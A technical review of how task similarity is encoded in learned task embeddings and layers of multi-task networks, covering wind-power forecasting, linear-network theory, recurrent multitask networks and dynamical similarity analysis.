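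In the wind network, the theorem doesn't establish how much of the farms' similarity structure survives once weather features are added. Finding out requires running the trained network and an untrained one on the same weather for all 36 farms and comparing their layer task vectors. In the brain-scan study described earlier, Leutenegger used two untrained versions of the same network. One kept the starting values of batch normalisation, a step that standardises activations using running averages, and the other first processed 50 batches of images to set these averages. The wind network also uses batch normalisation, so the untrained network should process some weather data before anyone measures its task vectors.

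### Feeding the embedding to one block or to all

The forecasting results provide some indirect evidence about the later layers. Schreiber and colleagues measured each network's skill, which is one minus the ratio of its error to a baseline's error, averaged over farms. The baseline was a fully connected network with a Bayesian embedding. On the wind data, a network that received the embedding only at the first block had a skill of 0.258 and an error of 0.136. One that received it at every block except the last had a skill of 0.254 and an error of 0.137.

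The later blocks evidently didn't need a fresh copy of the embedding. The first block must have passed on enough information about the farm, probably through the residual connections. But it need not have preserved the similarity structure, because a layer can change which farms are close together without losing information, as in the stretching example.

The paper's explanations are inconsistent on this point. When discussing these results, Schreiber and colleagues suggest that one block is enough for wind because wind farms are less correlated than solar farms. Later, when discussing how the networks adapt to new farms, they say that wind forecasting benefits from the embedding in all blocks because it is more nonlinear. The differences are so small that they may not need an explanation. Schreiber and colleagues test each network against the baseline but do not test the two versions against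 each other.

Neither version shows how well the network would do without any embedding. The earlier study by Schreiber and Sick included this comparison, with fully connected networks and 15 wind farms. Relative to separate networks for each farm, the average skill was −0.38 with the embedding and −1.83 without it. Almost all of this difference comes from one farm, where the separate network had an error of only 0.0072 and the shared network without an embedding had an error of 0.2001. For the other 14 farms, the benefit was much smaller, with an average skill of about 0.11 with the embedding and −0.04 without it. The embedding lowered the error on 13 of the 15 farms, so the network clearly used it.

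A network can use an embedding merely to identify the farm. In *On the Regularization of Learnable Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2024) warn that embeddings trained jointly with a forecasting network may become simple identifiers, and that the shared layers may come to rely on them. They tried several ways to prevent this, and the most consistent improvements came from disturbing the embeddings during training, for example by randomly setting some entries to zero or periodically resetting the whole table. This suggests that shared layers can depend too much on the exact vectors, but it doesn't show that the vectors lack similarity structure.

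The Bayesian embeddings in the wind study also add noise during training. They reduced the fully connected network's error from 0.229 to 0.184 but increased the convolutional network's from 0.136 to 0.169. Schreiber and colleagues think an untuned prior probably caused the increase.

### Copying a similar farm's embedding

To add a new farm, Schreiber and colleagues froze the shared layers and trained only a new row of the embedding table. They started the row either from the default initialization or from a copy of the most similar farm's row. They chose the existing farm with the smallest mean squared error on 10% of the new farm's training data. With seven days of quarter-hourly data, 10% is about 17 hours.

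Copying helped most when data were scarce. These are the average errors for wind farms with training data from spring, for the network that receives the embedding at the first block:

| Days of data | Copied row | Default row |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.163 | 0.187 |
| 14 | 0.181 | 0.199 |
| 30 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| 60 | 0.142 | 0.152 |
| 90 | 0.137 | 0.142 |

The advantage of copying fell from 0.024 with seven days of data to 0.005 with 90 days. The same pattern appeared when the embedding entered all blocks, where the seven-day figures were 0.161 with copying and 0.179 without. Copying was better for every amount of data in both versions, although the paper does not test the two starting points against each other.

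This is good evidence that what the network learned about one farm can be useful for another, but much weaker evidence that similar farms have similar embeddings. The method chooses a row by comparing errors, not distances between rows, and copying that row makes the network treat the new farm exactly like the old one, wherever the row lies. The method would work just as well if similar farms had embeddings far apart in the table's 12-dimensional space.

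Part of the benefit may not depend on choosing a similar farm. The shared layers have only received trained rows, so any trained row might be a better starting point than a random vector. Starting from the row of a randomly chosen farm, or from the average of all 36 rows, would show how much of the improvement comes from similarity.

Other ways of choosing the farm worked less well for wind. In a second experiment, Schreiber and colleagues assumed that the new farm had no power measurements. They picked the farm with the most similar wind speeds at a height of 100 metres, using dynamic time warping, which compares two series allowing for shifts in time. The network then used that farm's row without further training. Its average error was 0.188, against 0.202 for the baseline, but the difference was not significant. Some farms had errors above 0.5. Two farms with similar wind can have different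 turbines, and so need different power forecasts for the same weather.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Renewable-Power Forecasting* (2023) instead used recorded properties, such as location, turbine diameter and hub height, to choose the farm whose embedding would be copied. For solar farms, the copied embedding reduced the error by 19.6% on average compared with a physical model. For wind farms, it did worse than the physical model. The paper attributes this to the limited similarity among wind farms and the greater variation in wind speeds between locations. The network also differed in other ways, so the failure doesn't show that the recorded properties were the wrong ones.

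A small extension of the copying experiment would directly test the claim that similar farms have similar embeddings. For each new farm, one could run the frozen network with each of the 36 existing embedding rows and rank the rows by error. If the claim is right, the five best rows should be closer to each other than five rows chosen at random. The test needs no further training, and a random linear map could not produce a positive result, though it could produce the correlation of 0.9.

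## Why networks that behave alike can have different embeddings

A network's outputs do not fix the distances in its embedding table. Suppose the network reads the task embeddings through a linear map B, as it does with concatenation. Take any invertible matrix Q, multiply every task embedding by Q, and replace B with BQ⁻¹. Then

(B Q⁻¹)(Q w_m) = B w_m

Every task keeps its transformed embedding, so the network gives the same output for every input, however nonlinear the later layers are. This change to the internal vectors is therefore called function-preserving. If the embedding enters the network in several places, or also scales activations through a matrix S, each matrix that multiplies the embedding needs the factor Q⁻¹.

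If Q is the stretching layer from the earlier four-task example, two networks could make identical predictions even though the distances in their embedding tables correlate at −0.27. A suitable Q would also lower the wind-power network's correlation of more than 0.9 between the embedding table and the transformed embeddings, without changing any forecasts.

How much Q can change the distances between embeddings depends on the number of tasks. If v is the difference between two embeddings, their squared distance becomes vᵀQᵀQv. If there are no more tasks than dimensions and the table's rows are linearly independent, Q can turn the table into any other table with linearly independent rows. Q could regroup Changpinyo and colleagues' 11 tasks, with 25 numbers each, in any way. For 36 wind farms with 12 numbers each, QᵀQ has only 78 free entries to set 630 distances, which rules out many arrangements,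 but the distances can still change a lot.

Some properties of the embeddings stay the same under every Q. Identical rows stay identical, and a task halfway between two others stays halfway. If a flat boundary separates syntactic from semantic tasks, another flat boundary separates them afterwards, so a linear probe without a penalty on its weights can do equally well on both tables. However, Q can change which tasks are nearest neighbours.

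In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) changed the embeddings of trained image classifiers without changing their outputs. In a small network for handwritten digits, Cain multiplied the last hidden layer by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the classifier. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images changed by 0.13 on average. Of all the neighbours an image had before or after the change, 72% were neighbours both times. Cain concludes that 28% of the neighbours changed, but because each image had ten neighbours before and ten after, a 72% overlap means that about 16% were replaced. A convolutional network for colour photographs lost about as many neighbours, although its cosine similarities changed by only 0.05. Because Cain chose the matrices, the experiments show that networks with identical outputs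 can have different embeddings, but not whether training produces such differences.

### Two ways of penalising the weights

Training may favour some tables over others, and regularisation is one reason. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this in linear recommender models. The data matrix X has one row per user and one column per item. The model approximates X by XAEᵀ, where each row of E is the embedding of an item. They compared two training objectives:

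‖X − XAEᵀ‖² + λ‖AEᵀ‖²  (product penalty)

‖X − XAEᵀ‖² + λ( ‖XA‖² + ‖E‖² )  (separate penalties)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖·‖² is again the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

With the product penalty, the fit and the penalty depend on A and E only through the product AEᵀ. Doubling a column of A and halving the same column of E therefore affects neither, but it changes the angles between item embeddings. Steck and colleagues show that if the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one optimal solution gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of 0, although its predictions are as good as those of any other solution.

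The separate penalties remove this freedom because shrinking one factor makes the other grow. The solution is then unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines or distances. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique similarities are also the most meaningful.

They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and trained 50-dimensional embeddings. Three moderate rescalings of the solution under the product penalty gave very different item similarities. The separate penalties gave another pattern.

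Both kinds of penalty have counterparts in deep learning. Weight decay penalises each weight matrix separately. In these linear models, the product penalty is equivalent to dropout on the inputs, which randomly sets some of them to zero during training. Steck and colleagues note that dropout often gives better predictions on new data than weight decay does. Someone who chooses regularisation for predictive accuracy may therefore choose the kind that leaves the similarities undetermined.

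### Embeddings of length 1

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that cosine similarity is sound if training keeps every embedding at length 1, because rescaling the coordinates would break that constraint. Normalising the embeddings only after training does not fix the problem, because any rescaling has already changed their directions.

The point about normalising afterwards is right, but the proof about constrained training has a gap, because stretching one coordinate while shrinking another can leave an embedding's length unchanged. For example, the embeddings (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but now have a cosine of 0.5.

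With thousands of items in 50 dimensions, a rescaling is very unlikely to preserve all the lengths, so Bouhsine's conclusion should hold for most recommender systems. Task tables often have too few rows for this argument to apply. Cheng and colleagues' agent, for example, has 80 unit-length embeddings in 96 dimensions. If the embeddings are linearly independent and the agent reads them only through linear maps, some Q can turn them into any other 80 linearly independent vectors of length 1. The unit-length constraint therefore doesn't fix any of the 3,160 cosines between pairs of embeddings.

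### Four classes of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out which requirements fix the similarities in a hidden layer and which do not. They studied a two-layer linear network,

ŷ = W₂ W₁ x

whose hidden layer is h = W₁x. The training inputs are the columns of a matrix X, and the similarity matrix contains the inner product of the hidden vectors for every two inputs. They assumed that the hidden layer is wide enough not to limit the fit, and described all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error. Within this set they distinguished four classes:

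| Class | What the weights minimise besides the training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the data |

Compared with general solutions, least-squares solutions are further constrained only in how they respond to input directions that never occur in training. Their hidden-layer representations of the training data can vary just as much.

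In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues used a network that learned where 16 items belong in a hierarchy. A pea, for instance, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. They found weights with minimal error for which the items' hidden vectors formed the outline of an elephant. The similarity matrix of these vectors was highly structured but unrelated to the hierarchy. For the two minimum-norm classes, the hidden vectors looked random because they are unique only up to rotations and reflections, but their similarity matrices reflected the hierarchy.

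Braun and colleagues also ran random walks through each class of solutions. The correlation between the distance matrices of two least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Within either minimum-norm class, the correlation stayed constant. But the two minimum-norm classes determine different similarity matrices, so comparing networks across these classes gives an imperfect match even if their outputs are identical.

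### Which kinds of robustness matter

Braun and colleagues considered three possible advantages that could explain why a network would have one of the informative solutions, but only one of these advantages selects such solutions.

The error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁. Any way of splitting this product between the two layers gives the same error, so generalising well does not determine the similarities between hidden representations.

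Random noise of variance σ² in the inputs raises the expected loss by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖², which also depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to input noise therefore selects least-squares solutions, whose similarity matrices are almost arbitrary.

**Parameter noise.** Noise in W₂ does more harm when the hidden activations are large, because it multiplies them. Noise in W₁ does more harm when W₂ is large, because it passes through W₂ to the output. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of

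‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

and this is exactly what the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. Making the hidden layer ten times larger and W₂ ten times smaller would reduce the second term but increase the first a hundredfold. The two layers must therefore be balanced, and the balance fixes the similarity matrix.

A network can be accurate on new data and robust to noisy inputs even if distances in its hidden layer are unrelated to the task. For example, good forecasts of weather that a network wasn't trained on are not evidence that its embedding table is informative.

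### Elephants in a nonlinear network

Braun and colleagues then trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It started from small weights, and after training its similarity matrix reflected the ten digits. They optimised the weights again until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, viewed together as a picture, showed two elephants. Throughout, they required the network to assign every training image to the same digit as before.

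This kept the classifications but not necessarily the exact scores behind them. Stricter changes that preserve every output also produced a similarity matrix unrelated to the digits. One multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. Another adds units whose outgoing weights are zero, and a third duplicates units and halves their outgoing weights. All three made the network more sensitive to parameter noise, with duplication having the smallest effect, but none changed its test error without noise.

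The embedding table allows every invertible Q, since there is no nonlinearity between the table and B. A hidden ReLU layer allows only some, because mixing the units before a ReLU has a different effect from mixing them after it. The outputs therefore constrain distances between embeddings even less than distances in a hidden layer.

Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with hidden representations that no invertible matrix relates. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, give the example of XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR with one hidden unit for "at least one input is 1" and another for "both inputs are 1", by subtracting the second from the first. It can also use one unit for the input pair 01 and one for 10, and add them.

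| Input | Units for "both" and "at least one" | Units for 01 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 01 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 10 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 11 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The "both" and "at least one" units give 01 and 10 the same hidden vector and place 00 and 11 farthest apart. The other pair of units gives 00 and 11 the same vector and places 01 and 10 farthest apart. The outputs are identical, but the Euclidean distances between hidden vectors in the two layers have a correlation of about −0.79.

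In larger networks, Hermann and Lampinen found that two networks trained on the same task were less similar when the task was hard, which they attribute partly to such alternative solutions. They also trained networks to report both an easy, linear property of the input and a hard one based on XOR, and the similarities in these networks closely resembled those in networks trained only on the easy property. So distances in a multi-task network may mainly reflect what is easiest to compute, even if the network also represents harder distinctions.

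### Four tasks in two groups

An embedding table is the first layer of a network with one-hot inputs, so Braun and colleagues' results apply to it directly. If all tasks occur equally often, X is in effect the identity matrix and W₁X equals W₁. The two minimum-norm classes then coincide, so weight decay and robustness to parameter noise favour the same table.

To see what this table looks like, let the matrix Y have one column of outputs per task, and write its singular value decomposition as

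Y = U S Vᵀ

where the columns of U and V are orthogonal and have length 1, and S contains the singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the outputs vary along one pattern over the tasks. The inner products between tasks are

V S Vᵀ in the minimum-weight table, and V S² Vᵀ at the output.

The table thus contains the same patterns as the outputs, but it weights each pattern by its singular value, while the outputs weight it by the square of that value. The table and the map from the table to the outputs each contribute one factor of the singular value to the contrast between tasks.

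Consider four tasks in two groups, with tasks 1 and 2 in one and tasks 3 and 4 in the other. Each task has a fixed output of four numbers:

| Task | Output | Minimum-weight embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 2, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.71, −0.71, 0) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, 2, 1) | (1, −0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 2) | (1, −0.71, 0, −0.71) |

The singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The 4 corresponds to what all tasks share, the 2 to the difference between the groups, and the 1s to the difference within each group. At the output, the squared distance between two tasks is 2 if they are in the same group and 5 if they are in different groups. In the minimum-weight table, these distances are 2 and 3, so the grouping is present but weaker.

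Many other tables give exactly the same outputs. One is the identity matrix, which makes every task embedding a one-hot code, so all the information about how the tasks relate is in B. Another is the minimum-weight table with the rows for tasks 2 and 3 swapped and B adjusted to compensate.

| Embedding table | Squared distance, same group | Squared distance, different groups | Correlation with output distances | Sum of squared weights |
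|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum weight | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Identity | 2 | 2 | Undefined | 26 |
| Rows 2 and 3 exchanged | 3 | 2 or 3 | −0.5 | 17.5 |

If the embedding table is the identity matrix, the network treats tasks 1 and 2 as similar even though all the embeddings are equally far apart. If the rows are exchanged, every task's nearest neighbour belongs to the wrong group.

Weight decay favours the minimum-weight table only slightly. The exchanged table has 9% more squared weight. The identity has a large squared weight mainly because its rows have no shared part. Adding the best common vector to every row and choosing the best scale keeps the tasks equidistant and lowers the total squared weight to 16.5, 3% above the minimum. With weak weight decay, training may end long before such a small difference has much effect.

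### Does training choose an informative table?

The strangest of these tables exist only because someone constructed them. Training does not pick Q at random. Weight decay and small initial weights are both good reasons to expect training to produce a more informative table.

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, modelled how two inputs move apart in a hidden layer during training. They treated the parts of the network before and after that layer as arbitrary smooth functions. If the initial weights are small, the final hidden distance satisfies

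| h₁ − h₂ |² = c · | x₁ − x₂ | · | y₁ − y₂ |

where y₁ and y₂ are the correct outputs and c depends on how fast the two parts learn. One-hot codes are all √2 apart, so the squared distances in an embedding table should be proportional to the output distances. With c = 1, the formula gives 2 and 3.16 for the four tasks, close to the exact values of 2 and 3, even though it considers each pair in isolation. If the initial weights are large, the final distance depends on the input distance and the random initialization. As the input distances between tasks are all equal, only the initialization is left to make some pairs closer than others.

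The relative size of the two layers matters too. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training of two-layer linear networks that start with

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI

where λ, which is not the penalty strength here, is positive if the second layer starts out larger and I is the identity matrix. With very small training steps and no weight decay, this difference never changes. At the end of training, each singular value s of the outputs is therefore the product of a value a in the table and a value b in the map, with b² − a² = λ. Solving for a gives

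a² = √( s² + λ²/4 ) − λ/2

and replacing the singular values in V S Vᵀ by these a² gives the inner products in the table. For the four tasks, the results are:

| λ | Larger layer at the start | Squared distance, same group | Squared distance, different groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Embedding table | 20.2 | 20.5 | 1.01 |
| 0 | Neither | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 10 | Map B | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.44 |

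All three networks learn the same outputs, where the ratio is 2.5. If the table starts out larger, its rows hardly move and the tasks stay almost equidistant. If the map starts out larger, the distances between the table's rows closely follow the output distances. Software defaults can easily produce the first case, in which the embeddings are uninformative. PyTorch draws embedding entries with a standard deviation of 1, while the standard deviation for the weights of a linear layer with 12 inputs is only about 0.17. Weight decay gradually removes the imbalance, but training may end first.

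Weight decay must also apply to both layers. If it applies only to the map, growing the table's rows and shrinking the map always lowers the penalty, so there is no minimum-weight table to converge to.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each update from a small batch of examples, and the resulting noise influences which weights a network learns. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that in deep linear networks, almost all solutions with the lowest loss have hidden layers that are dissimilar between networks, but SGD noise favours solutions whose hidden layers match up to rotation and scale. The noise evens out the size of the gradients across layers, whereas weight decay evens out the size of the weights. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) proves that weight decay alone does not produce the same agreement between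 networks. When both are present, the outcome lies in between and depends on the learning rate and the strength of the decay.

For the four tasks, balanced gradients and balanced weights give the same table if all tasks have equal amounts of data and all outputs are equally noisy. If some outputs have noisier training data, Ziyin and colleagues' balance condition implies that differences in those outputs contribute more to the distances in the table, so two tasks could be far apart partly because of measurement noise.

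The reply therefore makes it reasonable to look for structure in an embedding table, but only some training procedures are likely to produce it. The mathematical results also mostly concern linear networks, and nobody has shown that they apply to a network that combines task embeddings with weather data or robot observations.

### What to measure and report

One possible remedy is to choose standard coordinates before measuring distances. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the vectors until they vary equally in all directions. This can work for thousands of inputs but not for a small embedding table, because whitening makes all the tasks equidistant if there are no more tasks than dimensions and the rows are linearly independent. It is better to measure quantities that Q cannot change.

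1. **Compare the transformed embeddings.** If several matrices read the embedding, join their results into one vector per task. Distances in the table itself can be reported beside these, but should not replace them.
2. **Compare the outputs.** Rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights changes the distances between transformed embeddings without changing what the network does. Output distances, such as Guo and Berkhahn's, are free of this problem. If tasks 1 and 2 are close in the table but not at the output, their closeness in the table is not evidence that the network treats them alike.
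3. **Try some function-preserving changes.** Multiply the trained table by several random invertible matrices, adjust B, confirm that the outputs are the same, and repeat the analysis. If the clusters disappear, they depended on how training happened to divide the work between the table and B.
4. **Report how the table was trained.** Give the initial scale of the embedding table and of the matrices that read it, the weight decay on each, any dropout or length constraint, and the optimiser with its learning rate and batch size. Without these details, readers can't judge whether training had any reason to place similar tasks together.

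## How task similarity changes through the layers of other networks

The wind-power study tracked its tasks only as far as the first linear map. Most studies that go further use small recurrent networks that learn many short laboratory tasks. In one task, a direction on a circle appears briefly, and after a delay the network must point the same way, or the opposite way in the "anti" version.

### Depth as time

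A recurrent network applies the same layer again at every time step. In simplified form, its state h changes according to

h(τ+1) = φ( R h(τ) + A x(τ) + w_m + b )

where τ is the time step, R contains the recurrent weights and x(τ) is the sensory input. A rule input, usually a one-hot code, specifies the task throughout the trial, and its weights form an embedding table with the rows w_m. Each row has one number per recurrent unit and enters the sum directly. There is no separate map B that could undo a change to the table, so the network's behaviour constrains the distances between rows more tightly than in the wind network.

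These networks have only one hidden layer, so any change in task similarity happens mostly over time rather than across layers. In the context period, the network receives the rule but no stimulus, so its state depends only on the task. Stimulus, memory and response periods usually follow, and the similarity structure can differ in each.

### Clusters of units and sums of vectors

In early work on such networks, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks and computed how much each unit's response varied across stimuli in each task. In networks with softplus activation, the units formed about 15 clusters, each of which varied in a different subset of tasks. Switching off one of these clusters impaired mainly the anti tasks.

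By this criterion, two tasks are related if they use the same units, and the result depends on the activation function. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU activation had over five clusters, while about 80% of those with tanh or a rectified tanh had only two, the minimum that the clustering method allowed. But tanh networks can still separate tasks along directions that combine many units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* confirms this by removing either units or these directions from the activity and scoring how selectively the removal impairs one of two unrelated tasks. In a tanh network, the score was 0.00 for removing units and up to 0.47 for removing directions. In a softplus network, the score for removing units was 0.59.

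Yang and colleagues also averaged each task's activity over stimuli near the end of the stimulus period. The step from the immediate pointing task to the delayed one was nearly the same as the step between the two anti versions:

delayed anti ≈ immediate anti + ( delayed − immediate )

The network could even perform the delayed anti task when given this combination of rule inputs instead of the usual one. Similar combinations failed for tasks that require judging whether two stimuli match.

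The rows of the embedding table showed the same kind of sums, so this part of the structure carried over from the table to the recurrent state. The success with combined rule inputs adds less evidence than it seems to. If the rows nearly satisfy the equation, the combined input is nearly the usual input, and the network will behave as usual whatever happens later in the network. The equation also does not imply that related tasks are close, because adding a delay could move both tasks a long way in the same direction.

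### Similarity in how activity evolves

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, explained why tasks share units. They trained networks on 15 tasks and looked for fixed points, which are states where the network would remain if its inputs stayed the same. A ring of fixed points, for example, can store a direction during a delay, because the state stays wherever on the ring it arrives. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable pattern of dynamics a dynamical motif, and they tested whether two tasks share one.

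1. Hold the other inputs constant and mix the rule inputs of the two tasks, (1 − α) u_p + α u_q, for 20 values of α between 0 and 1. This moves along a straight line between two rows of the embedding table.
2. Find the fixed points for each mixture.
3. Follow the fixed point that matters for the task. If it moves smoothly and its stability doesn't change, the tasks share it.

Two tasks that required sorting directions into the same two categories passed this test. A delayed anti task and a task requiring an immediate response in the stimulus direction did not, because the relevant fixed point jumped partway along the straight line between their rule inputs. Driscoll and colleagues point out that a jump can't rule out a shared motif, since a curved path between the same inputs might have no jump.

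For pairs of tasks, they also plotted the distance between the states just before the stimulus against the angle between the directions in which the states then moved. When two tasks needed similar computations, their states started closer together and moved in more similar directions. The rule input therefore seems to work by putting the state in a region where the dynamics suit the task.

The similarity between tasks changes during a trial. In one experiment, a network first learned an anti task without a memory period and a memory task without the anti rule. Driscoll and colleagues then trained only a new rule-input row for a task with both the anti rule and a memory period. The network's activity on the new task overlapped strongly with its activity on the anti task during the stimulus period, and with its activity on the memory task during the memory period. A distance matrix for the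 table has only one entry per pair of tasks, so it can't represent this change.

Ordinary distances can also fail to show shared dynamics. In networks that learned the memory task and its anti version, both tasks stored the response direction on one shared ring. Suppose the ring has radius 1 and the tasks use exactly the same points on it. The same stimulus then puts the two tasks on opposite sides of the ring, 2 apart. The distance is 0 if we average over all directions, because both tasks then lie at the centre, and it is also 0 if we compare trials with the same response. For networks like this, it makes sense to match trials both by stimulus and by response before concluding that two tasks have moved apart.

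Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks for each of 48 combinations of settings and computed which periods of which tasks used similar units. They used untrained networks as a control. The patterns agreed better between trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so the inputs and the architecture alone don't explain them.

Standard training tends to produce these motifs, but the tasks may not require them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks trained with a penalty for resembling existing solutions. These networks solved tasks such as the delayed pointing task with differently arranged fixed points, though their outputs had slight errors. They did better than standard networks on some harder versions of the tasks.

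### Tasks described in words

Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, measured task structure at more stages than the other studies. They replaced the rule input with written instructions for 50 tasks, such as responding to the weaker of two stimuli. A frozen language model reads the instruction, and a learned linear map turns the average of its final hidden states into 64 numbers. A recurrent network of 256 units receives these numbers along with the sensory input. The 64 numbers serve as a task embedding, but they are computed from text instead of looked up.

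At each stage, Riveland and Pouget tested whether a distinction between two tasks carries over to another pair. For instance, a linear decoder learns to tell "choose the stronger stimulus" from "choose the weaker stimulus" when both tasks use the second input channel. It is then tested on the versions of these tasks that use the first channel. A task's score is the decoder's average accuracy over all tests that involve that task.

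The score measures whether differences between tasks are parallel, not whether related tasks are close. In the earlier example of four tasks at the corners of a rectangle, a decoder that separates A from B also separates C from D. It still does after the layer stretches one axis sixfold, even though that layer's matrix correlation is −0.27. If the four vectors are orthogonal, however, the difference between A and B is perpendicular to the difference between C and D, so the decoder gives C and D the same value and its accuracy is no better than chance.

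Riveland and Pouget trained each network on 45 tasks and tested it on the other five without further training. They compared several language models with two sets of fixed vectors. The vectors in one set were orthogonal, while those in the other were combinations of ten vectors that each stood for a property, such as whether to choose the stronger or weaker stimulus.

| Source of the task vector | Correct on unseen tasks | Where parallel structure appears |
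|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal vectors | 39% | Absent from the vectors |
| GPT-2 | 57% | Learned linear map |
| BERT | 66% | Learned linear map |
| GPT-2 XL | 68% | Learned linear map |
| CLIP | 68% | Learned linear map |
| Sentence-BERT | 79% | Middle layers of the language model |
| Sentence-BERT, large | 83% | Middle layers of the language model |
| Combined property vectors | 88% | Built into the vectors |

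With GPT-2, BERT and CLIP, the score stayed low through every layer of the language model and jumped at the learned linear map. A random map would be expected to produce the high correlation seen in the wind-power network, but not this jump, so training evidently sharpened the task structure here. Sentence-BERT, which was trained to judge the logical relation between sentences, already had the structure before the map.

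The recurrent layer largely preserved the structure of its input. With the large Sentence-BERT, for example, the change from choosing the stronger stimulus to choosing the weaker one had a consistent direction in both the 64 numbers and the recurrent activity. This held even for a task left out of training, on which the network scored 82%. With GPT-2 XL, neither stage had a consistent direction for this change, and the network scored 6% on the same task.

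Across tasks, the score in the recurrent layer correlated at 0.606 with performance on unseen tasks, so it accounted for about 37% of the variation. The reported p-value implies about 450 data points, which is nine models times 50 tasks. Some models had more parallel structure and also performed better overall, which alone could produce a correlation in the pooled data. Correlations within each model would show whether a network does best on the tasks it represents most consistently.

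Riveland and Pouget also gave networks the instruction for the wrong unseen task. Performance fell most for the best models, and the scores for parallel structure fell too. The networks clearly used the instructions, but this result doesn't show that the parallel arrangement itself helped.

The orthogonal vectors provide more direct evidence that structure can arise after the task vector. Like Yang and colleagues, Riveland and Pouget combined the vectors of three practised tasks to replace the vector of an unseen one. This raised performance on unseen tasks from 39% to 60%. Since the orthogonal vectors contain no information about how tasks relate, the network must have learned some of these relations in the weights applied to the vectors, where a distance matrix computed from the vectors alone would not show them.

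### Dynamical similarity analysis

Fixed points take a lot of work to find and interpret. Dynamical similarity analysis, which Ostrow and colleagues developed, measures how similar two systems' dynamics are with a single number.

1. At each time step, join the current state to several earlier ones to form a longer vector z(τ). The added history makes it easier to predict the next step with a linear rule, even if the system is nonlinear.
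2. For each system, fit the matrix K that best predicts the next vector, so that z(τ+1) ≈ K z(τ).
3. Rotate or reflect one system's coordinates to make the two matrices as similar as possible, and measure the remaining difference:

d = min over C of ‖ K₁ − C K₂ Cᵀ ‖

Here C ranges over all rotations and reflections.

For example, suppose two networks each store a number, which shrinks by 10% at every step in the first network and by half in the second. Over six steps, their activations have a CKA of 0.87, which suggests that the networks are alike. But the fitted rules multiply the state by 0.9 and 0.5, which shows that the second network loses its number much faster.

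Because the analysis ignores rotations, two tasks that use identical rings in completely separate groups of units have a distance of 0. The analysis can therefore show that two tasks have the same kind of dynamics, but not that they share fixed points. The interpolation test of Driscoll and colleagues is better suited to checking for shared fixed points.

In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) compared the method with CKA and with Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations onto another and measures the mismatch. In their first test, on simulated systems with added noise, the new method had only a slight advantage.

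Their second test used trained networks and a compound task that combines several simpler ones. The reference networks learned the compound task with all their weights free to change. Other networks first practised some or all of the simpler tasks, and most of these then learned the compound task by changing only their input weights. If networks build the compound task from shared motifs, those that practised every component should resemble the reference most, those that practised only some should resemble it less, and untrained networks should resemble it least. Only dynamical similarity analysis produced this order, in a test with 72 networks for each training schedule.

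It was also the only measure by which networks with more similar dynamics had more similar accuracy, though this relation was weak and explained 12% of the variation. The method did not distinguish between different degrees of partial practice. The expected order came from the findings of Driscoll and colleagues, so the test shows that the method agrees with fixed-point analysis. Guilhot and colleagues don't establish why the other two measures failed. They also compare whole networks, so their results don't show how well the method would rank 15 tasks inside one network.

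### When the first layer and the later dynamics disagree

In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) applied dynamical similarity analysis to networks trained on 43 tasks that involve remembering and comparing objects, analysing the dynamics on 12 of the tasks. Some networks received pictures, processed by a pretrained vision model, and others received symbolic descriptions of the same objects. All received a one-hot task code through the same linear layer as the object information.

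Bai and colleagues froze the recurrent weights of a network trained on symbols and retrained only the layers before and after them on pictures. They compared this network with networks trained on pictures from the start. The activity entering the recurrent layer was still very different, but the dynamics inside that layer differed no more than between two training runs of the picture networks, as long as the analysis kept at least five principal components. Untrained recurrent weights did not produce this match.

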